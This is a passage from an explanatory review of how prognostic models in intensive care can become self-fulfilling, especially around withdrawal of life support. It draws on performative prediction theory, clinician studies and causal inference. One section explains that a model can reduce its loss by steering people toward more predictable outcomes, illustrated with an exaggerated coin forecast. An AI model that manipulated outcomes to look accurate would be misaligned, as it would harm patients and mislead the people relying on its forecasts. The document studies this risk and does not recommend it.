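It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss on the data resulting from its own use:

$$\theta_{PO} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

Neither stability nor optimality in a model guarantees the other. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that stability is much easier to check. Developers can retrain the model on the data its use produced and see whether it changes, but they must know what would have happened under every other model to confirm that it is optimal.

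Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if the loss function is well behaved and

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how much the data can change when the model changes, $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss rises on either side of the best model, and $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. The condition requires people's reactions to the model to be weak enough that each round of retraining changes the model less than the round before. If the condition fails, the model may never settle.

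For a single forecast scored by squared error, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are equal, so $\varepsilon$ must be below 1. In the coma example, this means that lowering the forecast by one percentage point must always lower the recovery rate by less than one point.

A cautious hospital might treat a random half of the patients with the test result even when the forecast is zero, a larger share as the forecast rises, and all of them once it reaches 13%. For forecasts up to 13%, the recovery rate would be 6.5% plus half the forecast. A model that first forecasts 5% would then move to 9%, 11% and 12% as its developers retrain it, approaching the true value of 13%.

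However, convergence does not guarantee a correct answer. At a hospital that treats fewer patients, the recovery rate might be 3% plus half the forecast. With retraining, the forecast would settle at 6%, and the model would look perfectly calibrated because 6% of patients would recover.

### How a forecast of no recovery becomes permanent

The hospital in the original example reacts more strongly. Suppose it treats everyone with a forecast of 10% or more, 3 in 100 patients when the forecast is 5%, and nobody when it is 1% or less. If the forecast starts at 5%, the retrained model predicts 1%. The hospital then withdraws life support from everyone with the test result, nobody recovers, and the next model predicts 0%, as does the one after it.

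Once doctors withdraw life support from everyone with a finding because they predict that nobody with it recovers, the prediction will therefore keep appearing correct. This will happen whatever the true chance of recovery with continued life support, even if a new drug raises that chance.

The same hospital could settle on a different forecast. If a researcher had left out the 80 patients who died after withdrawal, the first forecast would have been 25%. The hospital would then treat all of the next 100 patients, 13 would recover, and the retrained model would predict 13%. That forecast is also stable, because it is above the 10% threshold and so the hospital would keep treating everyone. Two stable forecasts are possible because the condition for convergence fails. When the forecast rises 8 points, from 5% to 13%, the recovery rate rises 12 points.

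This hospital ends at 0% or 13% depending on how the first developer labelled deaths after withdrawal. When a forecast is too optimistic, patients continue treatment and their outcomes show the error, but when it is too pessimistic, few or no patients continue treatment, so there are few or no outcomes to show that it was wrong.

Excluding patients who died after withdrawal does not help if doctors keep withdrawing life support for other reasons, because few treated patients may remain to learn from. If 3 patients are treated and 1 recovers, the estimated recovery rate is 33%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 91%. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish an outcome feedback loop, in which decisions change the outcomes used for training, from a model feedback loop, in which decisions determine which cases are available. Counting deaths after withdrawal as poor outcomes creates an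 outcome loop, while excluding them creates a model loop.

A hospital can discover that the 0% forecast is wrong if doctors treat a few patients despite it. If a doctor continued life support for ten patients with the test result, there would be about a 75% chance that at least one would recover. Such exceptions currently occur partly because hospitals have different habits. Prince and colleagues warn that predictions will influence outcomes more widely as more hospitals use AI. If many hospitals relied on the same model, there would also be fewer exceptions that could reveal its errors.

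Doctors' memory of past outcomes can make self-fulfilling predictions harder to escape. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the environment in the basic theory has no memory, so it reacts to each model as if it were the first. But after years without a single recovery, doctors may distrust a new, more hopeful forecast and continue to withdraw life support.

### Why the hopeless forecast has the lowest loss

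It would be natural to hope that the performatively optimal model is the one that serves patients best. In the coma example it is the forecast of 0%. If $q$ is the share of patients who recover when doctors see the forecast $\theta$, the average squared error is

$$q(1-q) + (q-\theta)^2$$

When the forecast is 13% and the hospital treats everyone, the second term is zero, but the first term is 0.113 because nobody can tell which 13 of the 100 patients will recover. When the forecast is 0% and the hospital treats nobody, both terms are zero, so the prediction scores perfectly even though 13 patients died who would have recovered with treatment.

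*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives a more general example with the same feature. The outcome is a positive number whose average always equals the model's prediction. Every model is therefore stable, because it produces data that confirm it, and the model that always predicts zero has the lowest loss. Miller and colleagues compare stable models to people in an echo chamber, who hear their own opinions repeated and cannot tell whether they are reasonable. They also show that a stable model can have the highest possible loss, even when it has only a small effect on the data. They propose minimizing the performative loss directly. For a model used in decisions about life support, this could make matters worse, because withdrawing treatment may produce the lowest loss.

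*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains that a model can reduce its loss by learning the patterns in the data or by steering people towards outcomes that are easier to predict. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a coin would come up heads 70% of the time, but a forecast above 50% raises that chance by a fifth of the excess. A forecast of 75% is stable, because the coin then comes up heads 75% of the time. The forecast with the lowest loss is about 83%. The coin then comes up heads only 77% of the time, but exaggerating lowers the loss because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

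One response is to choose a better goal. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) addresses the tension between forecasting outcomes accurately and steering people towards good ones. It proves that, under certain conditions, a single predictor can supply the best decision rule for many goals. A hospital could then choose its goal separately, such as survival in a state the patient would accept. But it would still need to know how outcomes depend on the predictions, and its existing records do not contain that information.

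Finding out requires someone to vary the predictions. Gower-Winter and Krempl propose assigning predictions at random and comparing the outcomes. If the outcome occurs at rates $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ after the two possible predictions, and $\bar{\alpha}$ is the average of these rates, the number of people needed in each group is about

$$N = 3.84 \times \frac{2\bar{\alpha}(1-\bar{\alpha})}{(\alpha_0-\alpha_1)^2}$$

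at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a difference between recovery rates of 5% and 1%, researchers would need about 140 patients per group, and for 5% and 4% about 3,300. Even these numbers give only about an even chance of detecting the difference. Random forecasts would also mislead families who are deciding whether a relative should live, so no ethics committee is likely to allow them for this purpose. Gower-Winter and Krempl themselves say that such tests can be ethically ambiguous in healthcare.

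### When the forecast leads to prevention

Most risk scores in medicine are meant to be self-defeating, in that they prompt doctors to prevent the outcome they predict. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors who see a high predicted risk prevent the low blood pressure with fluids and a steroid, and the model then appears to have overestimated the risk.

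Retraining can also make a model underestimate a risk that doctors have acted to reduce. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) give the example of a score for emergency hospital admissions in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. The score correctly assigns a higher risk to patients on a dangerous drug, so doctors take them off it, and fewer need emergency care. A new score fitted to the patients' original prescriptions and later outcomes will underestimate the drug's danger. If the new score replaces the old one, doctors may start to leave patients on the drug.

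Liley and colleagues assume that doctors always do more to reduce a patient's risk when the predicted risk is higher. They show that successive scores then either settle at a value that includes the effect of using the score or end up alternating between two values. They alternate when doctors react strongly. A high score prompts prevention, so the next score is low, doctors do less, and the risk rises again.

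Withdrawal of life support has the opposite effect to preventive treatment, because a higher predicted risk of death leads to more deaths. Successive forecasts then tend to move steadily in one direction, as in the fall from 5% to 1% to 0%. Liley and colleagues found only one point at which preventive scores could stop changing, whereas the coma forecast has at least two. Developers would probably become suspicious if preventive scores alternated between high and low, but when a coma forecast settles down, it looks as if the model is improving.

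### Harm that improves the AUC

A model can do harm even if nobody retrains it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) studies the effects of a hospital deploying a model once. Its simplified setting has one treatment and a model with one binary predictor. Before adopting the model, the hospital treated either everyone or no one. Afterwards, it treats only patients whose predicted probability is above a threshold.

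Under one definition, a model is self-fulfilling if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as before, and harmful to a group of patients if that group has worse outcomes under the new policy than under the old one. Wilkinson and Mertens instead ask whether a prediction helped bring about a particular patient's outcome. Under the AUC definition, a model that changes nothing is self-fulfilling, because its AUC stays the same.

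Their main example concerns radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, a hospital reserves it for patients with the best predicted survival, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours, so the hospital now treats patients who do not benefit instead of those who would.

As an invented example, suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour. With radiotherapy, 60 patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 with fast-growing tumours survive for six months, and the model's AUC is 0.60. Without radiotherapy, 60 with slow-growing tumours still survive, but only 20 with fast-growing tumours do. Under the new policy, 20 more patients die within six months, and the AUC rises to 0.71.

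Van Amsterdam and colleagues distinguish eight cases by what the model predicts, whom the hospital treated before, and whether the AUC rose or fell.

| The model predicts | The hospital now treats | Before the model, it treated | If the AUC rose, deployment was | If the AUC fell, deployment was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good outcome, such as survival | Patients likely to do well | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
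| A good outcome, such as survival | Patients likely to do well | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| A bad outcome, such as a heart attack | Patients at high risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| A bad outcome, such as a heart attack | Patients at high risk | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

When a hospital that used to treat everyone stops treating patients with a poor forecast, the other patients' outcomes stay the same because their treatment has not changed. If the AUC rises, the gap between the two groups' outcomes has widened, so the patients with a poor forecast are doing worse.

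Life support most closely matches the top row of the table. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if treatment never reduces the chance of the good outcome, such a model's AUC cannot fall after deployment, however accurate the model was on the old data. In their simulations, harmful models sometimes gained more than 0.1 in AUC, even without extreme treatment effects.

When the outcome is survival, their definition of harm is so broad that it counts any withdrawal from a group with some chance of survival as harmful, even if that chance is 1% and the patients would have refused the treatment needed to survive. Wilkinson's argument that some avoidable deaths are inevitable applies here, so a rise in the AUC is not enough to conclude that withdrawal was the wrong choice.

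### What calibration can and cannot reveal

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated both on the old data and after deployment, then for every group of patients either treatment did not change or the change made no difference to the outcome. They conclude that such a model is not useful for treatment decisions.

The proof by van Amsterdam and colleagues rests on one equation. Let $\pi_0(x)$ and $\pi_f(x)$ be the old and new treatment policies for patients with characteristic $x$, with 1 for treatment and 0 for none. Let $\mu_0(x)$ and $\mu_f(x)$ be the share with the outcome under each policy, and $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ the outcomes with and without treatment. Then

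$$\mu_f(x)-\mu_0(x) = \big(\pi_f(x)-\pi_0(x)\big)\big(P(Y_1=1\mid x)-P(Y_0=1\mid x)\big)$$

The model makes the same predictions before and after deployment. If outcomes match those predictions in both periods, the left side is zero, so at least one factor on the right is zero.

The coma example fits this pattern. The 5% forecast was calibrated on the old records but stopped being calibrated when the recovery rate fell to 1%. Once the forecast settles at 0%, it stays calibrated through every later update. Those updates change nothing, because the hospital was already withdrawing life support from everyone with the test result. A developer who compares only the latest two versions will miss the harm done earlier.

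Such a model can still be useful for decisions about life support. Suppose it identifies patients who will die whatever doctors do, and the hospital withdraws life support sooner. Survival does not change and the model stays calibrated, but the patients are spared days or weeks of intensive care. The equation covers only the recorded outcome, so it leaves out how a person dies, which can matter a great deal to the patient and the family.

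### Past withdrawal was neither constant nor deterministic

The eight cases assume that the hospital had previously treated everyone or no one, which is quite unlike the records behind prognostic models. In the coma example, doctors continued treatment for 20% of patients with the test result and all patients without it. In real data, the decision also depends on the hospital, the family and observations that nobody recorded. Van Amsterdam and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave policies that vary between patients, or involve chance, to future work.

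Without that assumption, a change in the AUC is much harder to interpret. Suppose that, before using the model, the hospital had also withdrawn life support from 20 of the 100 patients without the test result. If 80% of the other 80 recovered, this group would have had 64 recoveries. Adding the 5 among patients with the result would have brought the total to 69. Because the model's forecast for patients without the result is hopeful, the hospital now treats all of them, and 80 recover. Because its forecast for patients with the result is pessimistic, only 1 of them recovers.

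The AUC rises from 0.83 to 0.91. Total recoveries rise from 69 to 81, but four fewer patients with the test result recover. This case fits no category in the table, because one group gained and the other lost. In the simplified setting, a model that harms one group is also harmful on average, since nothing changes for the other group, but here the model is beneficial on average.

The calibration theorem also has a problem. The equation still holds if doctors choose at random whom to treat among patients with the same characteristics, with $\pi$ as the share they treat, but doctors do not choose at random. In the coma example, treating a random 20% of patients with a 13% chance of recovery would produce 2.6 recoveries per 100. The doctors achieved 5 because they partly recognized who would do well. A model could lead them to choose different patients without changing the number who recover.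 It would stay calibrated even though some patients died who would have lived under the old policy, and others lived who would have died.

When a model has many predictors, changes in recovery can also be hidden because they cancel out between groups with the same forecast. Suppose a model gives a 20% chance of recovery to two equally large groups, younger patients with severe injuries and older patients with milder ones. If recovery rises to 30% in the younger group and falls to 10% in the older, 20% of these patients overall still recover, and the model remains calibrated. Van Amsterdam and colleagues rule this out by using a single predictor with two values, so that each forecast applies to only one group.

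## Whether clinicians change treatment when given a prediction

A model can affect its own future data only if doctors act on its forecasts. The coma example assumed that a forecast of 5% would lead doctors to withdraw life support from 97 of 100 patients instead of 80. Real doctors may distrust the forecast or may already have reached the same conclusion. Researchers have tested whether predictions change doctors' decisions by giving them to doctors treating real patients and to doctors reading about hypothetical ones.

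### Tests with real patients

Murray and colleagues gave computer predictions to British neurosurgical teams treating severe head injuries and reported the results in *The Lancet* in 1993. The teams used some intensive measures less often for patients with the worst forecasts and more often for patients with better ones. A self-fulfilling prognosis requires a shift in this direction, but the result does not show that predictions lead teams to withdraw life support, since a patient can receive less intensive care and still be on it.

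SUPPORT, a large American trial, found that doctors did not change treatment when given predictions. Connors, Dawson and colleagues (1995), in *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients*, first observed 4,301 patients at five teaching hospitals. Only 47% of doctors knew when their patients wanted to avoid resuscitation, and 38% of the patients who died had spent at least ten days in intensive care. The researchers hoped that better forecasts and more communication would spare patients a prolonged death on life support.

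The researchers then randomized groups of doctors treating another 4,804 patients. Doctors in the intervention group received estimates of each patient's chance of surviving to each day up to six months, the likely outcome of resuscitation, and the expected disability at two months. A trained nurse also spoke repeatedly with the patient, family and staff about the prognosis and the patient's wishes.

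Practice hardly changed. Do-not-resuscitate orders were about equally common in both groups and came at about the same time (adjusted ratio 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.15). Patients who died had spent about the same time in intensive care, on a ventilator or in a coma in both groups (0.97, 0.87 to 1.07). Conversations about resuscitation were only slightly more frequent, at 40% of patients compared with 37%.

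SUPPORT did not report withdrawal of life support as a separate outcome, and its patients had nine different diagnoses, so it provides little evidence about comatose patients. It is still good evidence that doctors do not automatically limit care when a forecast is in the chart.

In *Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention* (2000), Lynn, DeVries and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the trial, collected 11 kinds of explanation for its failure. Critics had suggested, for example, that doctors ignored the nurses, that the forecasts were badly presented, and that the programme needed more time. Lynn and colleagues examined ten of the 11 and found none sufficient. The eleventh was that the trial's focus on individual decisions was itself a mistake.

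### Tests with invented patients

*Variability in physician prognosis and recommendations after intracerebral hemorrhage* (Zahuranec, Fagerlin and colleagues, 2016) analysed survey replies from 742 American neurologists and neurosurgeons. Each doctor read about two women with a brain haemorrhage, and the researchers randomly varied the women's age, race and severity of injury. Half of the surveys also included a prediction from the FUNC score, which estimates the chance of living independently 90 days after the bleed. In each case the woman's family asked what to do, and the doctor chose a level of treatment from 1 (comfort care only) to 6 (full intensive treatment).

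In *Surgical decision making in the setting of severe traumatic brain injury*, Williamson, Ryser and colleagues (2020) ran a similar experiment with 139 neurosurgeons at a conference. The surgeons read about two patients with severe head injuries and chose between brain surgery, medical treatment and comfort care. About half also saw estimates from CRASH, a prognostic model for head injury.

The table shows how the forecasts changed the doctors' recommendations. An odds ratio above 1 means that doctors who saw the forecast were more inclined to limit treatment than those who did not.

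| Invented patient | Forecast shown | Effect on recommendations | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman of 76, severe haemorrhage | 0% chance of independence | More limits on treatment | 1.61 (1.12–2.33) |
| Woman of 56 with a severe haemorrhage, or of 83 with a moderate one | 13% chance of independence | No effect | Not given |
| Woman of 63, moderate haemorrhage | 66% chance of independence | Fewer limits on treatment | 0.62 (0.43–0.88) |
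| Patient of 77, head injury, pupils reacting | 93% risk of death or severe disability | Comfort care rose from 3% to 13% | 5.4 (1.1–26.2) |
| Patient of 60, head injury, pupils fixed | 93% risk of death or severe disability | Comfort care rose from 21% to 32% | 1.7 (0.8–3.9) |

Williamson and colleagues report no effect for the 60-year-old, but the share of surgeons choosing comfort care rose by about 11 percentage points for that patient, compared with 10 for the 77-year-old. They had planned for 200 respondents, so the survey was probably too small to show whether there was an effect. Most surgeons who saw the estimates still recommended an operation, 70% for the 60-year-old and 55% for the 77-year-old.

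The haemorrhage result also has weaknesses. Only 22% of the doctors who received the survey replied. The effect of the 0% forecast was clear on the six-point scale, but it was only a trend when Zahuranec and colleagues divided the answers into limited and full treatment. They warn that past limits on care may have biased existing haemorrhage scores. If so, the experiment shows how those limits could influence new recommendations.

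Doctors may believe a prediction without acting on it. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) asked 51 oncologists to estimate the life expectancy of three invented patients with advanced lung cancer, then showed them a prediction from a hypothetical machine-learning model. The share of accurate estimates rose by 20.9 percentage points from 54.9%, but recommendations to discuss future care rose by only 1.3 points and referrals to palliative care by 0.7.

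The gain in accuracy means less than it appears to, because Parikh and colleagues counted an estimate as accurate if it was close to the figure from a published index, and they centred the model's numerical predictions on the same figure. An oncologist who copied the model's prediction was therefore certain to be counted as accurate. Telling oncologists only how a patient compared with their other patients made almost no difference to accuracy. Because all the model's numerical predictions were close to the index, the experiment cannot show whether oncologists would have rejected a wrong one.

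### Why the results differ

Doctors on a ward weigh a prediction alongside the patient's daily progress, the opinions of colleagues and the wishes of the family, whereas doctors in a survey see one number on one page and must make a recommendation at once. A doctor who accepts the prediction must still bring up resuscitation, and most patients in SUPPORT never had a conversation about it.

Averaging results across patients can hide the effects of forecasts. In the haemorrhage survey, the 0% forecast multiplied the odds of a treatment limit by 1.61, and the 66% forecast multiplied them by 0.62. Both forecasts changed what doctors recommended, but a study that averaged the two cases would have found no effect, because the product of these numbers is almost exactly 1. SUPPORT's main results are averages over all its patients, so they could hide opposite effects. Murray and colleagues looked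 separately at patients with good and bad forecasts, and found a change. The patients with the worst forecasts matter most for the feedback loop.

Some forecasts also give doctors little reason to change treatment. A doctor could reasonably choose either full treatment or comfort care for a patient with a 13% chance of independence. Strong evidence supports early palliative care for advanced lung cancer in general, so an oncologist has little reason to base a referral on whether the patient is likely to live 5 months or 20.

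Most of the effects in the surveys are smaller than the reaction in the coma example, where withdrawal rises from 80% to 97%, an odds ratio of about 8. With the haemorrhage survey's ratio of 1.61, withdrawal would rise to about 87%, and 13 patients in 100 would continue treatment instead of 3. The self-fulfilling effect would then build more slowly, and more patients would survive to show that the forecast was wrong. The estimate for the 77-year-old with a head injury is too imprecise to rule out a ratio of 8. All the survey figures are for recommendations, which families may reject.

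### What hospitals use now

Intensive care units have long used simple scores to estimate patients' risk of death. *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care*, a review, describes APACHE, SOFA and SAPS as widely used for this purpose. For patients with head injuries, doctors can use the free online CRASH and IMPACT calculators. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine tells users that the CRASH calculator can support clinical judgement but not replace it.

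*Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Critically Ill Adults with Moderate–Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* makes a weak recommendation that doctors counseling families treat two versions of the IMPACT model as moderately reliable predictors of death within six months. The models' data come from studies conducted between 1984 and 1997, and the online calculator gives no confidence interval, so a family may hear a single number that sounds more certain than it is.

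Doctors who have access to a calculator do not always use it. Letsinger, Rommel and colleagues (2017), in *The aggressiveness of neurotrauma practitioners*, surveyed 154 clinicians, mostly American surgeons. About half knew of the IMPACT calculator, and 45.5% of those never used it. About 37 respondents said it influenced their care. Of these, 27% (about ten people) said they moved sooner to a lower level of care, and 21.6% said they treated more aggressively. Respondents could choose both answers, and the study did not check their answers against patients' records.

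Machine-learning models are much further from routine use. *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit* (Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,263 studies of adult intensive care published between July 2020 and June 2024. Predicting death was the most common aim of the models still in development or validation. Only 25 studies brought a model into a clinical setting, and none of those models predicted death, though two made another kind of prognosis. No study described a model in routine use. For newborns, *Artificial Intelligence for Neonatal and Perinatal Mortality Prevention* found that none of 46 studies had reached even a prospective pilot.

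These reviews cover published research, so they can miss tools that doctors open in a browser, such as SCARS-1, a Swedish model that predicts survival 30 days after a cardiac arrest. Akademiliv's *AI supports doctors' hard decisions on cardiac arrest* (2023), from the University of Gothenburg's medical faculty, describes it as a free app that doctors may use, although it was still at the research stage and not part of the university hospital's guidelines. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Physician decisions on cardiac arrest supported by AI* quotes the project's leader, Araz Rawshani, as saying that he and several colleagues already use the models as "part of our process for deciding on the level of care".

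Rawshani adds that the app often confirms what the doctor already thinks. The model was trained on about 55,000 earlier patients, and its label, survival at 30 days, does not separate deaths after withdrawal of care from other deaths. Its agreement with a doctor may therefore partly reflect earlier doctors' decisions, but it could still persuade a doctor who was hesitating.

The model has an AUC of 0.97, but its most important predictor by far is whether the patient's heart regained a viable rhythm after arrival at the emergency department. Patients whose hearts never restart are easy to classify, so the model may be much less accurate for patients who are in a coma after their hearts restart, the ones doctors have to make decisions about.

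*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that chooses which hospital records to read and then predicts whether the patient will die. On 72 past cases, it did about as well as three intensive care clinicians who had every record, though it read only about half the records. For brain haemorrhage and head injury, it predicted better at 12 hours than three scores did at 24 hours.

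The clinicians rated the agent's prediction as at least defensible in 84% of their reviews, so they would probably take its predictions seriously. However, in 20 of the 33 cases where its 90-day prediction was wrong, at least two of the three clinicians were wrong too, so a doctor who consults the agent for a second opinion may often get the same wrong answer. The test used past records, so it could not show whether the agent's predictions would change treatment.

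### A model of doctors' choices

Most prognostic models unintentionally reflect doctors' decisions. Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026) set out to model those decisions explicitly in *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*. They invited 75 intensive care doctors at two Amsterdam hospitals to judge 25 invented patients each, and 36 finished. For each patient, the doctor chose to continue life support, continue it for a one-week trial, or withdraw it.

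The cases differed in 12 factors, including age, frailty, expected disability, and whether the patient or family would probably accept physical disability. The researchers fitted a logistic regression for three options. It gives continued treatment and the one-week trial a score each, $V_c$ and $V_t$, by adding up the weighted factors. The predicted share of doctors who would withdraw life support is

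$$P(\text{withdraw}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{V_c} + e^{V_t}}$$

A hypothetical patient is 70, slightly frail, and before this illness was expected to live more than five more years. She is not improving, she is not suffering severely, and she faces months more in intensive care. Her doctors expect brain damage to leave her needing tube feeding and constant or near-constant help, but her other organs should recover. The published weights imply that 6% of doctors would withdraw life support if she would possibly accept disability, compared with 51% if she most likely would not.

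The program shows percentages like these to the doctor, with colours to mark which factors favour continuing care and which favour withdrawing it. Nobody has yet tested its effect on real decisions. Several of the researchers work for or helped found the company that developed the technology.

This approach avoids the problem of missing labels because the program learns what doctors say they would do, which the researchers can observe. A doctor who sees "51%" learns about colleagues' opinions, but first has to enter a forecast of the patient's disability. If the doctor expected the same woman to have little or no neurological disability, the share choosing withdrawal would fall from 51% to 27%. The program cannot check whether the forecast is right, so if a doctor enters one that is too pessimistic, colleagues will appear to support it.

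Thoral and colleagues acknowledge that the program may reinforce majority opinion, but they think that showing percentages instead of giving advice partly reduces this risk. This may not help much when the percentages are lopsided. In one of their examples, only 9% of doctors would continue treatment, and a doctor in that minority might well defer to the majority. If later versions were trained on the judgments of doctors who had used earlier ones, opinions could converge without anyone learning more about recovery.

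The sample was also limited to doctors in one Dutch city, where the law lets doctors stop treatment they consider futile. The cases did not name a disease. Similar experiments found that members of the public chose withdrawal more often than doctors did, so the majority view among doctors may differ in either direction from what patients want.

The method could still be useful for research. Thoral and colleagues point out that existing intensive care databases lack the factors doctors use to make these decisions. If doctors recorded those factors for real patients, researchers would know much more about why treatment stopped.

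### Which parts of the loop have been observed

The strongest evidence that predictions change treatment comes from forecasts doctors make themselves. In the review by Abboud and colleagues, 59 of 81 studies linked withdrawal of care to the patient's prognosis or clinical condition. Severe injuries would produce this link even if forecasts had no influence. But doctors also record a poor prognosis as their reason for withdrawing care, and the studies of matched patients suggest that some patients who died after withdrawal would have recovered.

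In experiments, predictions from simple scores have changed what doctors recommend, and the study by Murray and colleagues suggests that they can also change care. The calculator for extremely premature infants comes closest to a full cycle, in which a model's predictions affect treatment and the resulting outcomes are used to fit a later model. Its first version appeared in 2008, and the second uses data on infants born from 2006 to 2012, so doctors could have consulted the first version before treating some of them. But both versions were fitted only to treated infants, and the data do not show whether the calculator changed who received treatment.

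The evidence for machine-learning models is even weaker. These models can learn to predict withdrawal of care, and doctors find some of their forecasts credible. But the only experiment reviewed here that measured decisions involved a hypothetical model and cancer patients. Prince and colleagues expect machine learning to make doctors more certain that a treatment is futile. If they are right, these models could influence doctors more than the older scores do.

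Nobody has yet documented a case in which a deployed model's prediction led clinicians to withdraw care and the patient's death then seemed to confirm the prediction. There also appears to be no study from 2025 or 2026 that measures how a deployed machine-learning model affects withdrawal of life support. Such an effect would be easy to miss, because a hospital's records may not show that a doctor looked at an app before speaking to the family.

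## Estimating recovery under continued treatment

A family deciding about life support needs to know how often similar patients recover if treatment continues. Causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what would happen under a chosen course of action, offers several ways to calculate this rate from hospital records. All of them require assumptions, some of which are doubtful for patients in a coma.

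### Defining the target

Let $X$ be the information about a patient at the time of the forecast, and let $Y$ be the recorded outcome, 1 for recovery and 0 for anything else. An ordinary prognostic model estimates the chance of recovery under the hospital's usual practice, including its withdrawals:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid X)$$

Now let $Y^{\text{continue}}$ be the outcome the patient would have if life support continued, whatever the doctors actually decided. Statisticians call this a potential outcome. For a patient who stayed on life support, it is the same as $Y$. For one who died after withdrawal, $Y$ is 0 and $Y^{\text{continue}}$ is unknown. The target, or estimand, is

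$$P(Y^{\text{continue}} = 1 \mid X)$$

In the example of 100 comatose patients with the same worrying test result, 20 continued treatment and 5 of them recovered. Treatment was withdrawn from the other 80, 8 of whom would have recovered if it had continued. The observed recovery rate is therefore 5%, but it would have been 13% if all 100 had continued treatment.

The 5% is the right number for some purposes, such as planning how many rehabilitation beds the hospital will need. *Estimating treatment effects in trials with outcome data truncated by death* (Pham, Kahan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a similar choice in clinical trials where some patients die before researchers can measure their quality of life. Researchers can count the death as a bad outcome (a "composite" strategy) or estimate what would have happened without it (a "hypothetical" strategy). For withdrawal of care, the composite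 strategy gives 5% and the hypothetical one 13%. Developers of prognostic models often do not make clear which quantity they are estimating, according to *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* (2020).

The target also needs a time limit and a treatment plan. *Prediction under interventions* (2023) defines it as the chance that an event happens before time $\tau$ if the patient follows a treatment strategy $a$ from the moment of prediction:

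$$R^{a}(\tau \mid X) = P(T^{a} < \tau \mid X)$$

Here $T^{a}$ is when the event would happen under that strategy. For a comatose patient, the event could be waking and the strategy two weeks of full intensive care. A three-day limit would miss anyone who wakes on day five.

Doctors also rarely make a treatment decision only once, as *Risk-based decision making* (2023) emphasizes; they can postpone it and reconsider. A family on day three may therefore be choosing between withdrawal now and a plan to continue until day seven, then stop if the patient has not improved. The chance of recovery is lower under this plan than under indefinite treatment, because some patients who would first improve after day seven would have their treatment stopped before then.

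### Three assumptions

Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, set out conditions under which existing records are enough to estimate such a target. They apply their methods to the risk of cardiovascular disease without statins, using data in which some people took statins. Withdrawal of life support raises the same kind of problem, since researchers want to predict outcomes without a decision that affected many of the recorded ones. If $A = 1$ means that treatment continued, the conditions are:

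- **Consistency:** if a patient's treatment continued, the recorded outcome $Y$ equals $Y^{\text{continue}}$.
- **No unmeasured confounding:** among patients with the same $X$, those who continued treatment and those who did not had the same chance of recovery under continued treatment.
- **Positivity:** for every kind of patient, $P(A = 1 \mid X) > 0$.

Consistency fails if "continued treatment" covers several different kinds of care. One patient may receive everything the hospital can offer, while another stays on a ventilator under an agreement that doctors will not start dialysis or attempt resuscitation. If a database records both as continued treatment, their average recovery rate will be lower than the rate under full care. Boyer and colleagues warn that such hidden differences are especially likely in electronic health records.

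Unrecorded hopeful signs also affect matching, a problem known as unmeasured confounding. It is hard to rule out because whether researchers can observe recovery depends on the same prognostic judgements that the model is meant to support, as Shen and colleagues point out in their study of experts' estimates.

Positivity can fail by chance in a small dataset, or because doctors always withdraw life support from a certain kind of patient. More records from the same hospital help only with the first problem. Trying to avoid confounding can also make positivity harder to satisfy. Each characteristic that researchers add to $X$ makes it less likely that they have missed a confounder, but it also divides the patients into smaller groups, some of which may include no one whose treatment was continued.

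### Weighting the patients who continued

Inverse probability weighting uses treated patients to represent similar patients whose care was withdrawn. Suppose 39 of the 100 patients in the example have moderate injuries and 61 have severe ones, and that severity is the only factor that influenced both recovery and the decision to withdraw care.

| | Moderate | Severe | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 39 | 61 | 100 |
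| Continued treatment | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Recovered | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Weight for each treated patient | 39/15 = 2.6 | 61/5 = 12.2 | |
| Recoveries after weighting | 13 | 0 | 13 |

Each weight is 1 divided by the share of the group that continued treatment. The 15 treated patients with moderate injuries represent all 39, so each counts as 2.6 people, and their 5 recoveries count as 13. The 5 treated patients with severe injuries represent 61, but none of them recovered. The estimate is therefore 13 recoveries per 100 patients, which is correct. In general,

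$$P(Y^{\text{continue}} = 1) = E\left[\frac{A\,Y}{P(A = 1 \mid X)}\right]$$

where $E$ is the average over all patients. Those whose care was withdrawn have $A = 0$ and add nothing to the sum, but they affect the weights.

Large weights make the estimate unstable. If one of the five treated patients with severe injuries had recovered, the estimate would have been 25.2% instead of 13%. Researchers often cap very large weights, which reduces such swings but introduces some bias, because the capped patients no longer represent their whole group.

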